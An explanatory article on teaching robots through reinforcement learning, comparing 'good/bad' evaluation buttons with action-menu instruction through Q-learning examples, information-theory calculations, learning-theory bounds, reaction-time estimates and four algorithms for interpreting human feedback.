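# Judging a robot's actions or choosing them: how good/bad buttons and action menus shape what a robot learns

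## Two ways to teach a robot by pressing buttons

In reinforcement learning, a robot or a simulated game character learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score well. This can take an impractical number of attempts, so since the early 1990s researchers have experimented with having a person help during the learning. That person is the teacher, and the robot or character is the learner.

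Two of the simplest ways to teach a robot need only buttons. In the first, the teacher presses "good" or "bad" after the robot has acted. This is evaluation, which researchers also call critique, evaluative feedback or evaluative advice. In the second, the teacher picks the action the robot should take from a menu of everything it can do. This is instruction, often called action advice or informative advice in the literature.

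### One robot, eight moves

Suppose a cleaning robot on a tiled floor can move to any of the eight neighbouring tiles. Its charging dock is a few tiles to the east with nothing in the way, so east is the only right move. At the start, the robot's program has no preference among the eight moves.

Suppose the teacher has the "good" and "bad" buttons. The program picks north at random, the robot rolls north, and the teacher presses "bad", which leaves seven candidates. Someone puts the robot back on its tile, it rolls south-west, and the teacher presses "bad" again. The lesson ends when the robot happens to roll east and the teacher presses "good". If the program never repeats a rejected move, this takes between one and eight attempts.

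In the second method, the teacher has eight buttons, one for each direction. The teacher presses "east" before the robot moves, and the lesson ends once the robot rolls east.

The example favours the menu because eight buttons fit on a remote control, the teacher can see the dock, and nobody presses the wrong key. Real tasks often fail to meet at least one of those conditions.

### What the robot's program keeps track of

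A state is the learner's situation as its program represents it. For the cleaning robot, the state could be just the tile it stands on. If the program doesn't record whether the dock is occupied, for example, it treats two situations that differ only in this way as the same state, and it will mix together the teacher's presses for both, even though the teacher can tell them apart. The action set is all the actions the learner can take in a given state, and its size is n, which is eight here. A policy is the rule that determines which action the learner takes in each state.

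The reward is a number the learner receives after each action, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Suppose the robot's designer sets the reward at +10 for reaching the dock and −1 for every other move, so that short routes score best. Rolling east from the first tile then earns −1 immediately, but it is still the right move because it leads toward the dock. The action value, or Q-value, is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state.

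Most experiments that compare the two interfaces use an algorithm by the name of Q-learning. It keeps a table with one action value for every pairing of state and action, and revises a single entry after each move. In the form that Najar and Chetouani (2020) give in their survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, the revision is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. Max Q(s′, a′) is the highest action value in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones.

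For example, let α be 0.25 and γ be 0.9, the settings that Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) used in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, an experiment with human teachers. Suppose that after some practice the table's value for rolling east from the first tile is 2. The robot rolls east, receives a reward of −1, and lands on a tile where the best of the eight values is 6.

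- The discounted value of the new tile is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.
- Adding the reward gives 5.4 − 1 = 4.4, the fresh estimate of what rolling east is worth.
- The old entry was 2, so the error is 4.4 − 2 = 2.4.
- A quarter of that error is 0.6, and the entry rises from 2 to 2.6.

The other seven entries for that tile don't change. The effect of the reward at the dock therefore spreads back through the table one tile at a time, which is a large part of why unaided learning is slow.

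The program still needs a way to turn the table into a policy. A common one is to take the action with the highest value most of the time and a random action occasionally, which Bignold and colleagues did with a probability of 5%. The random actions matter because an action that has done badly once or twice may have a value that is too low, and the program can correct it only by trying the action again.

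### Where the two interfaces differ

An evaluation concerns an action the learner has already taken, and an instruction concerns one it is about to take. A teacher with only "good" and "bad" buttons therefore can't object to a wrong move until the robot has made it, which can be dangerous at the top of a staircase, for example. Instruction can prevent the mistake, but Bignold and colleagues note that if the teacher steers the learner away from the best action, the learner may never find out that it was the best.

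Timing also creates a practical problem. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that people always respond to an action after a delay, and that their response may refer to one moment or a whole stretch of behaviour. If the robot moves twice a second, it may have crossed another tile by the time the teacher presses "bad", and the program has to decide which move the press refers to. Late instructions cause a different error, because the program may apply an "east" meant for one tile to the next tile instead.

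A teacher who wants the robot to go east can press "east" on an action menu whatever the robot was going to do, but with good/bad buttons the teacher can only judge the action the robot happened to take. A "bad" for north leaves the other seven directions open. A "good" identifies the right action only if the teacher reserves it for that action, and people may not. For *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of robots in training and asked how they would help. Some participants judged the robot against the demands of the task and some against its own earlier attempts; one remarked that its aim had "improved a lot". A teacher who judges by improvement could easily press "good" for north-east because it is better than what the robot did before.

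A teacher needs to know more to instruct a robot than to evaluate it. Bignold and colleagues argue that an evaluator does not need to know the solution, only to see the result of an action and judge it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say that to give useful action advice, a teacher should know a policy close to the best one. This advantage of evaluation depends on results showing up quickly. If a sofa stands between the robot and the dock, so that the right first move is west, a teacher who goes by visible progress will press "bad" for that move. To judge it correctly, the teacher has to know the route round the sofa, and anyone who knows the route could have pressed "west". The advantage also disappears when there are only two actions (n = 2), because a teacher who knows that one is wrong knows that the other is right.

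The last difference is the number of buttons. Evaluation needs two however many actions the learner has, while instruction needs one per action. The teacher must find the right one, so each press takes more time and effort as the number of actions grows. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes good/bad ratings as fast and low in effort but in need of more repetitions, because each rating has such low resolution. A fair comparison has to count both the number of presses and the time and effort each one takes.

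### Other ways to teach

Buttons cover a small part of what teachers do. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, use the example of a tennis coach, who shows the full stroke, adjusts the angle or force of the pupil's attempt, and sometimes praises or criticises. Showing the stroke is a demonstration, which requires the teacher to perform the task, as neither button interface does. Adjusting the attempt is a correction, which comes after the action, like an evaluation, but specifies what the learner should have done, like an instruction. A teacher can also watch two attempts and say which was better. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 141 papers for *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, class such comparisons as evaluation, along with good/bad presses, and class demonstrations and corrections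 as instruction, along with action advice. All these formats are used on robots, and Coroiu and colleagues, who reviewed 20 robot studies from 2020 to 2025, found no universal favourite. When Hilpert and colleagues let people answer in their own words, the replies included evaluation, corrective advice and demonstration. They also included two things that neither set of buttons can express: facts about the surroundings, such as a map of where the furniture stands, and a deliberate decision to leave the robot alone. A teacher with buttons can press nothing, but the program cannot tell whether that means approval, doubt or inattention.

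### The press and what the program does with it

The interface is what the teacher sees and presses, and the interpretation is what the program does with the press. Najar and Chetouani make this distinction by treating giving advice as one step and the learner's conversion and use of it as further steps. Metz and colleagues similarly distinguish the raw measurement, such as a button press, from its "translation" into something the learner can use.

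An interface also determines when the teacher can press its buttons, and this timing can change the feedback even when the buttons and the question stay the same. In a virtual-reality workshop, Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates while a robot fetched and carried, and asked them to rate with a thumb up or down whether it kept enough distance from others. For 21 participants the question appeared after every third crate, and the other 23 opened it whenever they liked. The prompted group gave about nine ratings each, 93% of them positive. The others gave about five each, 78% of them positive, and their ratings corresponded much more closely to how safe they later said they had felt. Part of the gap could come from this particular schedule, because the prompt appeared just as people completed a task, which may have put them in a generous mood.

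Interpretation can vary just as much behind a fixed interface. Go back to the update that raised the value of rolling east from 2 to 2.6. One option is to turn an evaluation into reward, adding 1 for "good" and subtracting 1 for "bad". The entry then ends at 2.85 after a "good" and at 2.35 after a "bad". Even with the teacher's disapproval, the value of rolling east has gone up, because the high value of the next tile outweighs a single press. A program that instead took "bad" as direct evidence that east is the wrong move would become less likely to choose it. Researchers call the first treatment reward shaping and the second policy shaping, and either can go with either set of buttons:

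| | Press becomes reward | Press bears directly on the choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| **"Good"/"bad"** | The program adds or subtracts a point for the move the robot made | The program makes that move more or less likely in that state |
| **Menu of actions** | The robot earns extra reward for the move the teacher named | The robot carries out the move the teacher named |

The lower left cell may look odd, but Najar and Chetouani cite a system of that kind, which Clouse and Utgoff built in 1992.

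Studies often change the interface and the interpretation together. Bignold and colleagues gave both of their groups two keys. In the evaluation group, a press added 1 to the learner's reward or subtracted 1 from it, and in the instruction group, it decided the learner's next move. If one learner improves faster under such a design, the cause could be the question the teacher answered or the way the program used the answer. This problem is milder for research on the teachers, which was Bignold and colleagues' main interest, but it remains. A teacher who sees the robot obey at once may well press more often or more carefully than one whose press slightly changes a stored number they can't see.

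Even specialists can confuse the two methods. Bignold and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Griffith and others as evidence that instruction helps a learner more than evaluation, and say the simulations' algorithm, Advise, asks the teacher to recommend an action. Najar and Chetouani classify the same 2013 work as evaluative feedback, specifically policy shaping. If their classification is right, the simulations compared two ways of interpreting a good/bad button press and did not use an action menu.

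## How much information one press carries

For a learner with eight possible actions, Bignold and colleagues count three bits for an instruction and one bit for an evaluation. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, and three such answers can tell 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 actions apart. Three bits is right for a learner that has no idea what to do, but one bit is usually too high for an evaluation because "good" and "bad" are seldom equally likely.

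### Evaluations and instructions in bits

In the earlier example of the cleaning robot on its first tile, we assume for now that exactly one of the robot's n actions is right, and that the teacher knows which one and never presses the wrong key. The program picks an action that has a chance p of being right, and the other n − 1 actions share the remaining chance equally.

Information theory measures an answer by how unlikely it was: an answer with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits. The teacher presses "good" with probability p and "bad" with probability 1 − p, so an evaluation carries on average

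H(p) = p·log₂(1/p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p))

For an untrained robot with eight moves, p is 1/8. A "good" carries 3 bits, but the teacher presses it only one time in eight. The other seven times the teacher presses "bad", which carries log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bit. The average is 0.54 bit per press, about half of what Bignold and colleagues allow.

An instruction answers two questions at once. It tells the program whether its own pick was right, which is exactly what an evaluation does and is worth H(p). If the pick was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, the instruction also tells the program which of the other n − 1 actions is right, and that is worth log₂(n − 1). So:

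information in an instruction = H(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(n − 1)

For eight actions this gives:

| Chance that the robot's pick is right | Evaluation | Extra from naming the action | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 (untrained) | 0.54 bit | 2.46 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 1/2 | 1.00 bit | 1.40 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 0.95 (nearly trained) | 0.29 bit | 0.14 bit | 0.43 bit |

An evaluation carries one bit only when the robot is right half the time. By then an instruction has dropped to 2.40 bits, so no single learner gets both of the figures that Bignold and colleagues quote.

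The menu carries more information than the good/bad buttons only when the robot makes a mistake. A "good" identifies the right action as surely as a menu press does, but a "bad" rules out only the action the robot took. With n possible actions, that leaves log₂(n − 1) bits still to find, or 2.81 bits for eight actions. As training goes on and the robot errs less often, the menu's average lead shrinks from 2.46 bits per press to 0.14. With two actions the menu has no lead, because a "bad" also identifies the right action. With a hundred actions and an untrained robot, a good/bad press carries 0.08 bits and a menu press carries 6.64.

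These figures are upper limits on what a program could learn from a press. To reach them, the program would have to track how likely each action is to be right and update those probabilities correctly. A program that only adds or subtracts a point of reward, as in the reward shaping example, will usually learn less from the same press.

### Learning by elimination

The information can also be measured in presses and wrong moves, which are easier to picture than bits. In the earlier lesson, the robot tries its eight moves at random and never repeats a rejected one. The right move is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so the robot makes an average of 3.5 wrong moves before finding it. With n moves, the average is (n − 1)/2.

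The teacher presses a button 4.375 times on average. This is slightly less than the 4.5 moves the robot would otherwise need to try, because after seven "bad" presses the eighth move must be right and needs no trial. For n possible moves, the average number of presses is (n − 1)(n + 2)/(2n). Together, the presses provide the same 3 bits as one instruction, or about 0.69 bit each on average. Later presses carry more information than the first because fewer moves remain.

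Three yes/no answers would have been enough if the program could choose its questions, because each answer would halve the list of possible moves. It could first ask whether the right move is one of north, north-east, east and south-east. After a "yes", it could ask whether the move is north or north-east, and if the answer to that is "no", whether it is east. When the robot rolls north and waits for the verdict, the program learns only whether north is right, and the answer is nearly always no. The robot can't roll in four directions at once, so the program can never use an evaluation of an executed action to ask about half the list.

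*PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) analyzes the general version of this problem. The learner has to find the right label for each example, and can ask whether the label belongs to any set on a fixed list. The paper measures the difficulty of telling a group of candidate labels apart by the number of questions needed in a row. This measure is proportionally higher for a strategy that separates only some of the candidates. For a group of eight, it is seven if every question concerns a single candidate, and no list of questions can bring it below log₂ 8 = 3. Asking about a large set doesn't necessarily help, because a set that contains every remaining candidate always gets a "yes".

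The robot could ask such questions by lighting up four of the neighbouring tiles on a screen and asking whether the right one is among them. The teacher would still need only two buttons, but would have to know the right move before seeing any result, as with a menu. This would remove the main convenience of "good" and "bad" buttons.

### From one tile to a whole policy

The robot has to learn a move for every tile. If the right move on one tile gives no clue about any other, the mistakes on each tile add up, and a robot that learns from evaluations makes an average of 3.5 wrong moves per tile. A robot that also acts first but is then told the right move makes at most one wrong move per tile, and 7/8 of one on average. Learning from evaluations therefore leads to four times as many mistakes on average, or n/2 times as many when there are n actions.

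Tiles are usually related, though, and a program can exploit this. Suppose the designer knows that the right policy is one of 1,000 candidates. On each tile, the program picks the move that the largest number of candidates would make.

- If the move is wrong and the program hears the right one, it discards every candidate that voted for anything else. That is at least half of them, because the right move can't have had more votes than the winner. The program makes at most 9 mistakes before only the right policy is left.
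- If the program hears only "bad", it can discard just the candidates that voted for the rejected move. With eight moves, the most popular one has at least an eighth of the votes, so each mistake removes at least an eighth of the candidates. The program may make up to 51 mistakes.

Researchers call feedback of the second kind bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only what the chosen machine pays. Daniely and Halbertal (2018), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, bounded how much worse this feedback can make a learner, for any set of candidate policies and any order of states. The result dates from 2013. If some candidate agrees with all the feedback, a learner that hears only "correct" or "incorrect" makes at most 8n·log n times as many mistakes as one that hears the right action, where n is the number of actions and the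 logarithm is natural. They also show that for some sets of policies the ratio is at least (n − 1)/2. For eight actions, the worst-case ratio is therefore between 3.5 and 133, a range too wide to help a designer much.

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) showed in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* that the ratio is at most a constant times n, without the extra factor of log n, for learners that choose partly at random. A learner that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances can't avoid that factor, because whoever picks the sequence of states and right answers can predict its guess and make sure it is wrong.

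These are worst cases over all possible sets of policies, and a particular robot may do much better. In *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) found what determines the number of evaluations needed for a given set when the states come at random from a fixed source. For each state, they count the alternative actions that feedback in other states can't rule out, then add up the counts. In a corridor where the candidate policies only go forwards or back, a robot with eight moves has one alternative per tile. Guessing at random among n actions takes about n evaluations to get one action confirmed as right. Their algorithm reduces this number by using the first few confirmed actions to halve the list of plausible actions in each state. It then guesses only within the shorter list, and repeats the process until one action remains.

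### When no policy fits all the answers

Real feedback contains contradictions, so a learner can only try to do nearly as well as the best candidate policy. The theory counts the mistakes the learner makes beyond that policy's own. Daniely and Halbertal found that "correct"/"incorrect" feedback multiplies this excess by about √n, leaving out logarithms, where n is the number of actions. For eight actions, that is a factor of 2.8. The excess keeps growing with the number of rounds under either kind of feedback, so the smaller ratio does not mean that contradictions make evaluation more efficient.

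Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, noticed that the evidence for the √n factor relied on examples with many right answers at once. For examples with one right answer, they found that the excess after T rounds grows like the smaller of √(nT) and the number of candidate policies plus √T, again leaving out logarithms. With eight actions and 10,000 rounds, √(nT) is about 283, while fifty policies plus √T is 150. A program choosing among fifty policies therefore loses little by receiving only "correct" or "incorrect", but for one choosing among many thousands, the excess is larger by the full factor of √n.

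*Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, by the same group (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), covers the case where only the final policy matters, not mistakes during training. It compares how many training examples a learner needs when told only "correct" or "incorrect" with how many it needs when told the correct action. With contradictory feedback, the ratio between the two falls to a constant as the designer requires a final policy closer to the best candidate. Without contradictions, the ratio stays proportional to n. The paper's learner first guesses at random and uses its correct guesses to work out which policies are worth trying. It then spends the rest of its time averaging out the noise, which takes about as long with either kind of feedback.

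This doesn't help a person with two buttons. The number of examples in their guarantee grows with n⁹ + 1/ε², where n is the number of actions and ε is how much more error the designer will accept than the best candidate policy makes. For eight actions, n⁹ is about 134 million, and 1/ε² exceeds that only when ε is below about 0.01%. A human teacher might supply a few hundred or a few thousand presses, so it is safer to assume that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to n, unless there are few candidate policies.

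### How robots differ from the theory

The theory's ratios of mistakes apply when the robot acts alone and the teacher then either judges the move or names the right one. An instruction usually arrives before the robot acts. If the teacher presses "east" on every tile where east is right and the robot obeys, it makes no wrong moves during the lesson, so the ratios don't apply to it.

Most of these results also assume one right action per state, but a robot can often pass a table on either side. If three of its eight moves are acceptable, a robot learning by elimination makes an average of 1.25 wrong moves before the first "good", compared with 3.5 if only one is acceptable. With m acceptable moves out of n, the average is (n − m)/(m + 1). An instruction identifies one acceptable move but doesn't show whether others are too. Evaluations therefore compare better with the menu when several moves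 are acceptable. The bounds by Daniely and Halbertal allow several right answers, and those by Erez and colleagues allow a few, but Filmus and colleagues leave this extension for later work.

A larger difference is that a robot's next state depends on its last action. Results that assume states are drawn at random from a fixed source, including those by Hanneke and colleagues, don't cover this. A robot that rolls north by mistake ends up on a tile that a well-trained robot would never visit, and the teacher has to help it there too. The upper bound by Filmus and colleagues is more robust, because it holds even if an opponent picks each new state after seeing what the learner did, and a robot's surroundings are no worse than that. But it counts every mistake equally, whether the robot loses a few seconds or falls down the stairs.

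### When the teacher presses the wrong button

So far the teacher has been perfect. Suppose instead that one press in five is wrong. (Bignold and colleagues measured the accuracy of real teachers in their Mountain Car experiment; 20% is just a round figure for the arithmetic.) On a menu, let the wrong presses fall evenly on the seven other buttons. The information that gets through is what the program would learn from a perfect press minus the uncertainty that the errors introduce. With an error rate e, the most that one press can carry is

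- 1 − H(e) for "good"/"bad", which is 0.28 bit at 20% error
- log₂ n − H(e) − e·log₂(n − 1) for a menu, which is 1.72 bits at 20% error with eight buttons

Teacher error removes more bits from a menu instruction than from an evaluation (1.28 against 0.72), but it removes a larger share of the evaluation's information. The evaluation still carries 0.28 bit only if the robot is right half the time. For an untrained robot, an evaluation with 20% error carries only 0.13 bit. An instruction with the same error rate carries nearly fourteen times as much, compared with between five and six times as much when the teacher is perfect.

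With a fallible teacher, a single "good" no longer identifies the right action, because an untrained robot's wrong moves earn more "good" presses than its right ones. The robot picks the right move one time in eight, so a teacher who is right 80% of the time correctly presses "good" in 10% of all cases. The same teacher wrongly presses "good" for a wrong move in 17.5% of all cases. After a "good", the chance that the move was right is therefore only 36%. If the teacher names a move from the menu instead, the chance that it is right is 80%.

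An action menu can therefore have a high error rate and still carry more information per press than good/bad buttons. A press on an eight-button menu carries more than one bit, the most a perfect evaluation can carry, as long as the error rate is below about 37%. When the robot is untrained, a menu press carries as much information as a perfect evaluation even if the teacher presses the wrong button 52% of the time. An action menu is probably harder to use than two buttons, so its error rate may well be higher, but it would have to be much higher to cancel the advantage early in training.

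The kind of error also affects how much information a press carries. If a teacher who means "east" only ever slips to one of the two neighbouring directions, the eight-button press carries 2.08 bits at 20% error instead of 1.72, provided the program accounts for this pattern. Repeating a press helps with slips of the finger, but not when the teacher is mistaken about the route, because they will press the same wrong button again.

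Wrong presses also mislead a program that learns by elimination. If the teacher presses "bad" for the right move, the robot rules it out and tries the seven others, none of which is right. Filmus and colleagues show a similar effect for whole policies. When a learner receives only "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback, each answer that contradicts the best policy can, in the worst case, lead to a number of extra mistakes proportional to n.

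### How long a press takes

Hanneke and colleagues point out that people can answer "Is this an image of a horse?" much faster than they can pick the right category from a long list. The usual way to estimate such a difference is Hick's law, which the psychologist William Hick proposed in 1952. He sat in front of ten lamps with a key under each finger and pressed the key for whichever lamp lit up. His reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps in use. In its common form, the law is

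T = a + b·H

where T is the reaction time, H is the uncertainty about which key will be needed, in bits (log₂ of the number of keys if all are equally likely), and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the task.

In Hick's experiment, b was about 200 milliseconds per bit. Choosing among eight keys involves two more bits than choosing between two, so by this estimate a choice from the menu would take 0.4 seconds longer than "good" or "bad". Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020) show in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* that the difference can be much smaller. In one study they review, two months of practice cut b from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit. When people only had to press the key that vibrated under their finger, the number of keys made practically no difference. Liu and colleagues also reanalysed data from people who selected highlighted commands on a screen and found between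 4 and 32 milliseconds per bit. Eight arrow keys laid out like a compass would probably come close to that, unlike a list of joint movements for a robot arm.

Hick's law also leaves out most of what a teacher does. It describes how quickly people react when they already know which key goes with which signal, so it excludes the time needed to work out the route to the dock or find an unfamiliar button. Liu and colleagues note that if people check the items one by one, the time grows in proportion to the number of items, not its logarithm.

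In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons tested whether having more possible responses makes teaching slower and harder, as they expected. In one part of the study, 72 people taught a simulated lunar lander, either by steering it with four controls or by giving a thumbs up or down to a video of a landing. The researchers found no statistically clear evidence that steering was slower than rating, and people felt about as confident doing it. But people reacted more slowly to a side task while steering, which suggests that steering took more attention. The researchers suggest that people don't consider every possible response before choosing one. The result doesn't apply directly to an action menu, because participants steered through a whole landing, and those who rated had to watch one first.

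Information and time can be combined in one measure:

bits per second = I / (d + b·log₂ k)

Here I is the information per press, k is the number of buttons, and d is the time for everything except choosing among the buttons, such as watching the robot and deciding what to answer. To illustrate with invented timings, suppose d is 1 second for both interfaces and b is 0.2 seconds per bit. An evaluation then takes 1.2 seconds, and an instruction from eight buttons takes 1.6 seconds.

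| | "Good"/"bad" | Eight-button menu |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained robot, perfect teacher | 0.45 bit per second | 1.88 bits per second |
| Untrained robot, 20% error | 0.11 bit per second | 1.07 bits per second |
| Robot right 95% of the time, perfect teacher | 0.24 bit per second | 0.27 bit per second |

This example's weak point is that it uses the same d for evaluations and instructions, even though a teacher with a menu has to work out the right action first. If an evaluation takes 1.2 seconds, a perfect teacher of an untrained robot can spend up to 6.6 seconds on each instruction before the menu delivers fewer bits per second than evaluation. Once the robot is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 1.8 seconds, and a teacher who has to think about the route will exceed it.

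Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people made more errors when they pressed faster. Once errors destroyed more than about 0.6 bit per response, pressing even faster lost more information than it gained. On an eight-button menu with evenly spread errors, this loss corresponds to an error rate of about 8%.

The time the robot takes to move also counts toward d. If each move takes 2 seconds and the teacher has to wait for it, an evaluation takes 3.2 seconds and an instruction 3.6. The menu's extra 0.4 seconds then matters less, and for the nearly trained robot its advantage in rate over "good" and "bad" grows from about an eighth to about a third.

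## What the robot takes "good" and "bad" to mean

The figures for information per press are based on the assumption that "good" means the move was right and "bad" means it was wrong. But researchers have built learners on four different readings of the two buttons, and the same presses can produce a different policy under each.

### One lesson, four readings

Suppose the cleaning robot is on the tile next to its dock. It can roll straight in, swing in from the side, or roll back to the previous tile, where its only move is forward again. The teacher wants it to roll straight in. During the lesson, the teacher presses

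- "good" four times and "bad" once (by mistake) for rolling straight in
- "good" once for swinging in
- nothing for rolling back
- "good" every time the robot rolls forward from the previous tile

Reward shaping adds each press to the robot's ordinary reward. If h is +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for silence, the Q-learning update becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

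A press then also raises or lowers the value of the moves that led up to it, because action values include later rewards.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns to predict the press instead. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, argue that a person who judges a move has already considered where it leads, so the program doesn't need to add up future presses. In its simplest form, the program keeps a prediction H for each action in each state and moves it towards every new press:

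H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ h − H(s, a) ]

The robot takes the action with the highest predicted reward. This is Q-learning with button presses as the only reward and a discount factor of zero.

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, a program that treats each press as a "right" or "wrong" label. Each label is correct with probability C, the teacher's consistency. The program counts how many more "right" than "wrong" labels each action has and uses that to calculate how likely the action is to be the right one.

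COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) reads "good" as "better than what you usually do". MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, change the policy directly with each press:

θ ← θ + α h ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

π(s, a) is the probability that the robot takes action a in state s, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. ∇π is the direction to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) makes the change larger for actions the robot rarely takes.

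The table shows the four rules applied to the lesson, with a discount factor of 0.9, no reward apart from the presses, and a consistency of 0.8. For COACH, the three moves start out equally likely, and α is set to 2, an unusually large value, so that six presses have a visible effect.

| Reading | Straight in | Swing in | Roll back | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reward (action value) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 4.74 | Shuttles between the two tiles |
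| TAMER (predicted press) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | Swings in |
| Advise (probability) | 93% | 6% | 1% | Usually rolls straight in |
| COACH, "good" for swinging in came last | 31% | 61% | 8% | Usually swings in |
| COACH, "good" for swinging in came first | 91% | 5% | 4% | Usually rolls straight in |

TAMER ranks swinging in higher because its single "good" gives a better average than the four "good" presses and one mistaken "bad" for rolling straight in. Advise ranks rolling straight in higher because it compares the surplus of "good" presses, which is three against one. With COACH, the order of the presses matters because "good" means better than what the robot currently does. A "good" for swinging in means it is better than rolling straight in if the robot already does that nine times out of ten, but only better than a random move if the robot is still moving at random.

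### How praise can trap a learner in a loop

Rolling back earns the robot nothing, but its next move then earns a "good", and it can repeat the two moves forever. After discounting, those presses add up to 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 4.74. Docking earns at most 1 and ends the attempt. The teacher could break the loop by pressing "bad" whenever the robot rolls back, or the designer could set γ below about 0.62 so that later presses count for less.

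Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. They attribute it to a habit of giving more praise than criticism. Of 46 people who had trained learners in their earlier studies, 45 gave more positive than negative reward overall. Nineteen of the 46 had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley. They fitted a model to each of these trainers' button presses and used it as the reward for new learners with various discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, the learner did as badly as possible under all 19 models, but it collected more predicted praise than it did with γ = 0, when it usually drove well.

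The 19 people had been training a learner that ignored future presses, and they might have pressed differently for one that took them into account. In a second experiment, Knox and Stone therefore set the discount factor, γ, before training began and had 42 people teach a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 tiles. The success rate fell as γ rose. Some people adapted, and one who taught with γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. But the presses of 35 of the 42 people still left at least one loop where the robot could collect more reward than punishment.

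Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, also found that people often reward a learner for going in loops. They had 39 people rate single steps by virtual dogs learning to follow a garden path into a house. Ratings from 36 of them would give the dog a net reward for repeating a loop of steps, even by that person's own account of which rewards and punishments a dog would accept.

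In a later experiment, 180 people trained a dog that learned during the training. Some dogs treated feedback as evidence of which steps were right, while others tried to collect as much praise as possible. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. The others kept collecting praise on the path, and their teachers didn't reduce it. Simulated teachers succeeded with the praise-collecting dogs by saving rewards for the final step into the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden, but people didn't teach this way.

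Designers can add extra rewards without changing which policy is best, but only if the rewards meet a mathematical condition, which is roughly that they cancel out around any loop. Griffith and colleagues note that infrequent or inconsistent human feedback can violate this condition. A teacher also violates it by praising every step forward and ignoring every step back.

### What TAMER gives up

TAMER avoids these loops because it never adds up future presses, but this also means the teacher has to show it what to do in every kind of situation. If someone leaves a chair in the corridor, a robot that only predicts presses keeps making the moves that earned praise before the chair was there, while a robot with docking as its goal could find its own way around.

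Knox and colleagues tried TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The program used only two measurements, the distance and the angle to an object that the trainer moved around. It estimated the next press by averaging presses from similar past situations, so a single stray press matters less than in the docking example. Knox used "good" and "bad" buttons on a presentation remote to teach Nexi five behaviours, including approaching the object and keeping a conversational distance from it. The approach behaviour took 27 minutes of active training.

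Knox had designed the algorithm, so this doesn't show that anyone else could do the same. Even so, several sessions failed, nearly always because the trainer misunderstood what Nexi was doing or sensing. Most often, the tracking cameras had lost the object without the trainer noticing, so the researchers added an alarm for this.

Knox and Stone (2014) later found a way for the robot to take future presses into account again. Their learner, VI-TAMER, treats the task as continuing after the robot reaches the goal, so reaching it no longer ends the praise. This reduced the loop problem and in some cases removed it.

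### Turning labels into probabilities

Suppose an action has received g "right" labels and b "wrong" ones. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is C^g × (1 − C)^b. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)^g × C^b. Advise starts from even odds and applies Bayes' rule, which gives

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = g − b. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones are worth as much as two "right" labels and none "wrong". For Δ = 2:

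- if C = 0.8, P(right) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94
- if C = 0.55, P(right) = 0.3025 / (0.3025 + 0.2025) = 0.60

At C = 0.55, the teacher would need to give 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to reach 94%. At C = 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips, and the formula gives 0.5 however many the teacher gives.

The formula considers each action separately. If only one action in a state can be right, labels for the other actions count as evidence too, and Griffith and colleagues give action a the weight

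C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The program then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is the same as giving each action a weight of (C / (1 − C))^Δ, which is 4^Δ for C = 0.8. In the docking example, the weights are 64, 4 and 1, which scale to 93%, 6% and 1%. For an untrained robot with eight moves, a single "good" gives one move a weight of 4 and leaves the other seven at 1. That move's share is 4/11, the 36% calculated earlier for a fallible teacher.

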